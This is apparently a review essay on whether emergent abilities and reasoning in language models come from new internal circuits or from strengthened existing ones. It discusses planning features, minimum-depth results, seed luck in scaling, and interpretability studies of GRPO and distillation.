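Hanna and Ameisen examined the models with transcoders, which imitate a model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. They looked for features that represented the coming word, such as "accountant", before the model had chosen the article "a" or "an".

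| Model size | Features for the coming word on "an" examples |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Very few active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Many active when the model is right, noticeably fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | Many active in both cases |

Multiplying these features by five substantially raised the probability of "an" in examples where a model had failed to choose it. Setting them to zero in successful examples lowered that probability. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters responded too, so they seem to have a similar circuit whose first part is often too weak. These interventions are causal evidence for the strengthening account.

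When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features but froze all the others, the effect was much smaller. The "accountant" feature therefore works mainly through other features that make "an" more likely, as part of a circuit with several steps.

The two smallest models may lack the circuit altogether. But each model needs its own transcoders, which may miss a feature that the model represents in an unusual way. Hanna and Ameisen also had only one model at each size, so they could not tell whether small models can't form the circuit or can but usually don't.

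The circuit does not seem to give models a general ability to plan. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for a rhyme in a couplet, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme but did not reliably choose earlier words that led up to it. The researchers suggest that models learn to plan separately for different tasks, starting with common and useful ones. Planning could therefore improve smoothly across many tasks even as models form several new circuits.

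Attention heads may also be organised differently in larger models. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that several statistics of attention heads were similar across smaller Qwen2.5 models, but most of these statistics changed at 14 billion parameters. They do not show what the heads contribute to any task, and the amount of training text may have differed between the models.

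Hanna and Ameisen say that open research on circuits in models above 8 billion parameters is still rare, and Li and Subramani studied models of up to 4 billion. Many of the best-known emergent abilities appeared only in larger models, so researchers have hardly compared circuits across the sizes at which those abilities emerged.

### A task that needs a minimum number of layers

Some circuits may be impossible in a small model because they need more layers than it has. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) studied a task in which the model has to follow a chain of facts: "Alice lives in Switzerland. Bob lives with Alice. Charlie lives with Bob. Where does Charlie live?" Answering takes three steps, from Charlie to Bob, from Bob to Alice and from Alice to Switzerland.

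Muşat proves that a chain of D steps requires at least log₃(2D) layers. The proof assumes that a position can attend only to positions with which it already shares some information, and that attending to a position retrieves everything it contains.

Each step uses two links, one between two mentions of the same name and one between the two names in a sentence, so in a chain of D steps the question and the answer are 2D links apart. In each layer, a position can extend the stretch of the chain it holds by at most that stretch's own length on each side, so the stretch can at most triple in length. After t layers it covers at most 3^t links, and it can't reach the answer unless 3^t is at least 2D. A chain of three steps has six links and requires at least two layers, since 3¹ is too small and 3² is 9.

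In experiments, later steps in the chain did require more layers. Muşat trained 64 transformers with one to eight layers to output every name along the chain, and the error on later names fell only in deeper models. But when he trained another 64 to output only the final answer, all of them failed on three-step chains, even those with eight layers. The eight-layer models had more layers than the theoretical minimum, so they probably could have held the circuit, but training did not produce it.

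A 24-layer transformer trained with the intermediate answers as targets developed its circuit in stages. After a long plateau, an induction head suddenly formed and solved the first step. Later heads then reused its output to solve the second, third and fourth steps. This favours the view that each added step rests on a new mechanism, although most of the circuit for the last step already existed.

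### Does minimum depth refute the metric objection?

Muşat calls his result a "very strong counterargument" to Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that emergence can be a product of the metric. The result shows how an ability could require a real minimum model size, since changing the metric cannot give a model a layer it lacks. But Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out such abilities. Their argument was about published curves, and we cannot tell from a theorem about one task which of those curves had a cause other than the metric.

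The theorem also relies on assumptions that real attention heads need not satisfy. A real head can spread its attention over every position, whether or not they share information. If the model's vectors were long enough, a single layer could in principle collect the whole list this way and then use a very large MLP to follow the chain. The theorem does not rule out this solution, but it would be extremely inefficient, so depth probably still matters in practice.

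Scores can rise gradually with depth even when each problem requires a minimum number of layers. If a test contains chains of many lengths, each additional layer might let a model solve somewhat longer chains, so its average score would rise in small steps. A model that is too shallow to solve a problem can also guess the right answer, or get partial credit for ruling out some of the options.

The bound is also far too low to explain why models with billions of parameters gain new abilities. Pythia-70M has six layers, and 3⁶ is 729, so the theorem permits it to follow chains of up to 364 steps. Depth also doesn't increase steadily with size, since Pythia-410M has 24 layers and Pythia-1B has 16. The real minimum depth is likely higher than the bound, but nobody has shown that it matches the depth at which a well-known ability appears.

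### When a sudden jump is partly luck

Most comparisons between model sizes use one training run per size, so which sizes appear to have an ability can depend on chance. Suppose a model scores 80% if it learns a circuit and 0% if it doesn't, and the probability of learning it rises from 10% to 90% over five model sizes.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Series A | Series B | Series C |
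|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 56% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The average rises by 16 points at each step. A researcher who trains one model per size sees only a single series, such as A, B or C. About 57% of possible series contain a single jump from 0% to 80%, but the jump can come after any of the first four sizes. Someone with only series B might conclude that a model must be at least size 5 to learn the circuit, although half the models of size 3 can learn it.

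*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports this pattern in small transformers. The researchers trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly.

When the researchers followed one seed number across model sizes in a similar counting task, scores jumped suddenly for some seeds and rose in an almost straight line for others. Scores jump when one model falls in the low cluster and the next in the high one, and they rise smoothly when the models stay in one cluster whose typical score gradually improves. The seed number has no special meaning, because the same number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

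The addition models still formed two clusters when the researchers measured the highest loss on any token of the answer. This metric is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the clusters. The result suggests that the successful models had learned something the others lacked. However, the researchers stopped every addition run after 30,000 steps, so some of the models that failed might have succeeded with more training.

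Capacity also affected whether models learned these tasks. Successful addition models appeared suddenly at three layers or two heads per layer, but most runs failed until the models were larger. In the counting task, one-layer models always failed on sequences longer than those in training, regardless of width. A circuit can therefore be too large for the smallest models, while somewhat larger models can hold it but rarely learn it. In a single series of models, the ability may first appear well above the minimum size it requires.

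### Two clusters in language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the same researchers started from trained Qwen2.5 models instead. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the readout with random ones, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different random replacements.

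With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most models with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to 0%. With 10%, the scores split into a cluster near 0% and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all the models scored at about 25% or higher. Models with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level with 10%. The loss on MMLU answers also formed separate clusters, while the distribution of the ordinary training loss had a single peak.

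This shows that luck can affect a multiple-choice score in a real language model, but it is weak evidence about how the ability first emerges. A score near 0% means the model did not produce a valid letter, so the two clusters mainly separate models that relearned the answer format from those that didn't. Each model also started with most of its original weights and much of its knowledge.

The researchers also trained language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", because English moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit the training questions, so the researchers used sentences like this one to test which rule each model had learned.

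Most three-layer models scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger models had settled on a rule, but chance influenced which one. The smaller models may have had weak versions of both rules or a different mechanism. The researchers measured only outputs, so they could not tell which. Comparing the circuits of six-layer models that learned different rules would show what distinguishes them. Looking for the same parts in the three-layer models would show whether those parts already existed in a weaker form.

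## Does training for reasoning add mechanisms or use those already present?

Most of the abilities discussed so far appear during pre-training. Reasoning models acquire others in post-training, when developers train a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to work through problems at length before answering. The resulting models abandon failed approaches (backtracking) and check their own results far more often than base models do.

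Base models already show some of the reasoning behaviours that researchers have described as emergent. *NeuReasoner* (2026) cites earlier work in which base models spontaneously produced "aha moments", where a model stops and corrects itself. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues counted the word "Wait", a rough sign of self-checking, in answers to competition problems. A base model used it about 0.3 times per response. The version trained for reasoning used it about 5.7 times, in responses twice as long.

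Comparisons of model internals mostly find that post-training strengthens parts the base model already has and changes when the model uses them. Some also find attention heads that join a circuit only after post-training, but it is much less clear that these heads do anything new.

### How reinforcement learning on checkable problems works

Developers train models to reason in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict worked solutions token by token. If a stronger model wrote the solutions, researchers call this distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and a program checks the final answers. A common version, called GRPO, has four steps:

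1. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, for example 16.
2. The program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each solution gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of the others less probable. It limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

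If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program doesn't score the steps in between, but if solutions that include a check are right more often, training will make checking more common.

If all 16 of the model's solutions to a problem are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one right answer in only about 15% of groups of 16. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start from solutions that the model already writes occasionally, although many small updates could still build something the base model lacked. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model can learn from solutions it would never have written.

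### An early case: which box holds the apple?

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a simpler ability before reasoning models became common. A model reads a list of what seven boxes contain ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and has to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

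The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some heads find the right object's position in the list, others pass this position on, and a last group attends to that position and copies the object. The circuit scored 66%, as high as the whole model, when the researchers fixed every head outside it at its average output.

The same 72 heads scored 72–73% in the arithmetic-trained models. The original heads had improved, but on their own they accounted for less than half of the 16-point gain. A circuit search from scratch in these models found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads had the same functions as the original heads.

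Prakash and colleagues patched head outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B to find out which step had improved. Patching the heads that copy the object recovered the full gain, but their output is nearly the finished answer. Patching the heads that pass on the position also raised performance substantially. This result is more informative because Llama-7B still had to use the position to find the object.

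Entity tracking therefore fits the strengthening account well, even though the circuit more than doubled in size. But Llama-7B could already do the task far better than the 14% expected by chance, so the experiment examines how an ability improves rather than how it first appears.

### Steering a base model through a solution

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models can already carry out the steps that reasoning models use. They first used a sparse autoencoder with very few features to sort about 430,000 sentences from reasoning models' solutions by their activations. Between 10 and 20 categories described the sentences reasonably well.

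For each category, the researchers then trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the base model's activations about a third of the way through its layers. They adjusted the vector until the base model became more likely to write the reasoning model's next sentence and less likely to write its own. They also trained one general vector on randomly chosen stretches of reasoning.

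In the main experiment, the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model reads along. At each token, the reasoning model's activations indicate which category of step should come next, and the researchers add the matching vector to the base model. The base model's weights never change. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this hybrid gave the following results:

| Base model | How developers trained the reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered |
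|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning (QwQ-32B) | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

In the last pair, the researchers steered only 12% of tokens. With the two smallest base models, the hybrid recovered much less of the gap, possibly because the steering vectors for those models were less precise.

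Venhoff and colleagues conclude that pre-training gives a model most of its reasoning mechanisms and that post-training teaches it when to use them. Their control experiments support a weaker version of this claim. In the last pair, the general vector alone raised the score from 63.4% to 76.8%, closing 58% of the gap. Adding random vectors, or the right vectors at random moments, gave about 77–78%. Using the specific vectors at the right moments therefore added about 7 points, or roughly a third of the gap. The rest of the gain came from pushing the model generally towards writing like a reasoning model.

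The reasoning model determined how strongly to steer as well as when. At each step, the researchers tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. They argue, correctly, that about 15 vectors cannot contain the answers to hundreds of different problems, but the reasoning model could also have passed on information through its repeated choices between tokens.

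### How much can a few tokens change?

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test using only the models' outputs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school math competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

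The base model can thus write almost all of a good solution. But the trained model still contributed roughly 250 tokens to each solution, out of an average of about 6,200, and a single token can determine the method used in everything that follows. The trained model's tokens may result from computations that the base model cannot do, as may a value patched in from a late layer.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way, with no further help, recovered 35% of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a stronger effect, in which fixing the first two tokens could bring a base model close to its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. A single word cannot teach a model mathematics, so this part of the gain must come from abilities the base model already had.

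Zhang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning only makes a model produce its most likely solutions more consistently, as the strengthening account might suggest. They sampled solutions from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so a solution that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on AIME. The AIME result is not conclusive, because the sampling method is approximate and often produced repetitive text on long problems. But it suggests that the trained model favours solutions that the base model can write but gives a fairly low probability.

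### Do new attention heads form?

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, reached a different conclusion by comparing circuits. For each model, they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the model's typical way of starting a solution, and kept the strongest connections as its circuit. They called an attention head emergent if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's. After distillation, the circuit retained about two-thirds of the heads in the baseline's circuit and gained a substantial number of emergent heads.

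Park and colleagues then followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through both kinds of training, extracting a circuit every 100 steps. In supervised fine-tuning, many heads joined the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. With GRPO, far fewer heads joined. They joined and left as the average reward rose and fell, and the final set was small. The researchers interpret this as a search in which training keeps the heads that help and drops the others.

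This difference fits how the two methods work, since supervised fine-tuning can move a model's output much further from what it would normally write than GRPO can. But in Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO also added many heads to the circuit after step 500. The researchers suggest that this model started out weaker at mathematics, so training had more to add.

The method cannot show that the heads were new. A head that falls just below the cut-off in the baseline and just above it in the reasoning model counts as emergent, even if its contribution hardly changed. The researchers also traced the baseline on openings such as "To determine the" and the reasoning model on openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem", so some heads may differ because of the text rather than the training. Running both models on both kinds of opening would separate the two effects.

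Park and colleagues tested the heads by setting the output of 5 to 10 of them to zero in two distilled models. As controls, they also zeroed heads that appeared only in the baseline's circuit and heads from a circuit for trivia questions. AMC is an easier math competition than AIME.

| Heads switched off | AIME 2024, 1.5B | AIME 2025, 1.5B | AMC, 1.5B | AIME 2024, 7B | AIME 2025, 7B | AMC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
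| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Baseline-only heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem. In the larger model, switching off any of the three groups raised the AIME 2024 score by three or four problems. In a small trial on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers replaced head outputs with averages instead of zeros. Doing this to the emergent heads hurt performance about as much as doing it to the baseline-only heads. These ablations are weak evidence that the emergent heads have a special role in reasoning.

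Some of the heads also seem to have mattered before training, as the strengthening account predicts. When the researchers halved the output of GRPO's emergent heads in the baseline model, its AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3 to 3.3. But that is a difference of only three problems, and the model's MATH score rose from 56 to 63. Increasing the same heads' output by 30% also raised the MATH score, to 60, so the heads' effect on mathematics is hard to interpret.

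A comparison within one model also suggests that reasoning doesn't need separate heads. Qwen3-8B scores 80 on AIME 2024 when it writes out its reasoning and 30 when it doesn't, yet Park and colleagues found no heads that belonged only to the reasoning circuit. The same heads can therefore support very different performance, depending on what the model writes. The comparison doesn't show where the heads came from, because post-training had already shaped both modes.

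### Which internal features change?

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes in features instead of heads. They fitted one sparse autoencoder to activations from the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its checkpoints during GRPO training. The autoencoder's dictionary could therefore include features that formed during training.

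The features changed smoothly over 13 checkpoints. Most of the change occurred in about ten features, and the change was much larger in late layers than in early ones. The features that grew stronger mostly represented the form of a solution, such as arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem became weaker.

Adding the strengthened features to the starting model raised its strict score, which required the right answer inside a particular wrapper, from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. This gain came largely from formatting. The share of responses with the wrapper rose from 9% to 60%, while a lenient score that ignored the wrapper changed only modestly, so the strict score, like exact match, exaggerated the gain in ability.

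Longer training did improve reasoning, raising the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps. But about 86% of the growth in the features came in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly, so that growth probably does not explain most of the later gain. Du, Tang and colleagues also fitted the dictionary to activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A mechanism that works only in the middle of a solution, such as one that triggers backtracking, could easily be missing from it.

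A separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used 29 school mathematics problems that the model had failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct. It could therefore already solve these problems before the training, but harder problems would better test whether training can add something new.

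### Are the findings in conflict?

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare different things. Prakash and colleagues found that more than a hundred heads joined the circuit, while its steps stayed the same in the same models. New heads can carry out existing steps, so the heads that Park and colleagues found are compatible with the claim by Venhoff and colleagues that base models can already carry out the steps of reasoning. A model could also carry out new steps using only existing heads, by connecting them in a new way.

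People disagree about what counts as a mechanism. In the hybrid experiment, the base model carried out each step, but the reasoning model determined when. A model needs some internal computation to detect that an approach has failed and trigger backtracking. If post-training builds this computation, it adds a mechanism in the sense used here, even if the base model could already backtrack. The experiment cannot show whether the base model has a weak version of this computation, because the reasoning model supplied the timing.

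Researchers could test this by giving a base model partial solutions that contain a mistake, then probing for a signal that the solution has gone wrong. If the probe finds one, and removing it makes the base model slightly less likely to write "Wait", the mechanism already exists in a weak form. If removing the signal changes nothing, post-training may have built the connection between the signal and writing "Wait". Patching the relevant heads' outputs from the reasoning model into the base model would then show whether the base model lacks only that connection.

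### What had the base model already read?

The label "base model" can be misleading in these comparisons. Pre-training text may include worked solutions, and recent web text may include transcripts from reasoning models. A base model trained on many of these could have learned to backtrack and check its work before post-training began. Reinforcement learning would then appear to reuse existing mechanisms, but only because they had formed during pre-training, possibly suddenly.

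The strong effect of a single opening word is easier to explain if the base model was trained on such transcripts. Zhang and colleagues describe "Alright" as a cue from Qwen3's training data, and the word may work because careful solutions tend to follow it in that data. But it could also work if the base model had learned only from ordinary explanations that begin in a similar tone.

The choice of models makes this problem worse. The only pair in the hybrid experiment that involved reinforcement learning started from a Qwen2.5 model, and much of the other evidence also comes from the Qwen family. The baselines in *Thinking Sparks!* and the main model that Du, Tang and colleagues studied had already been through instruction training, so any mechanism that formed at that stage would count as already present.

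Results from Llama models suggest that the effect of training for reasoning may depend on the base model. The hybrid recovered only 3% of the gap on MATH500 for Llama-3.1-8B, and GRPO brought more new heads into the circuit of Llama-3.2-1B than into that of the Qwen model. But the first comparison involved distillation, and both Llama models were weaker at mathematics, so neither result isolates the effect of the pre-training text.

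A controlled experiment would train two base models from scratch on the same text, with reasoning transcripts added for only one of them. After giving both models the same reinforcement learning, researchers could compare how much of each model's final circuit existed before that step. If only the model trained on transcripts reuses existing parts, the present findings mostly reflect the training data of recent base models. If both models do, ordinary text is enough to build the parts of reasoning, and the view that post-training strengthens existing mechanisms becomes much more convincing.
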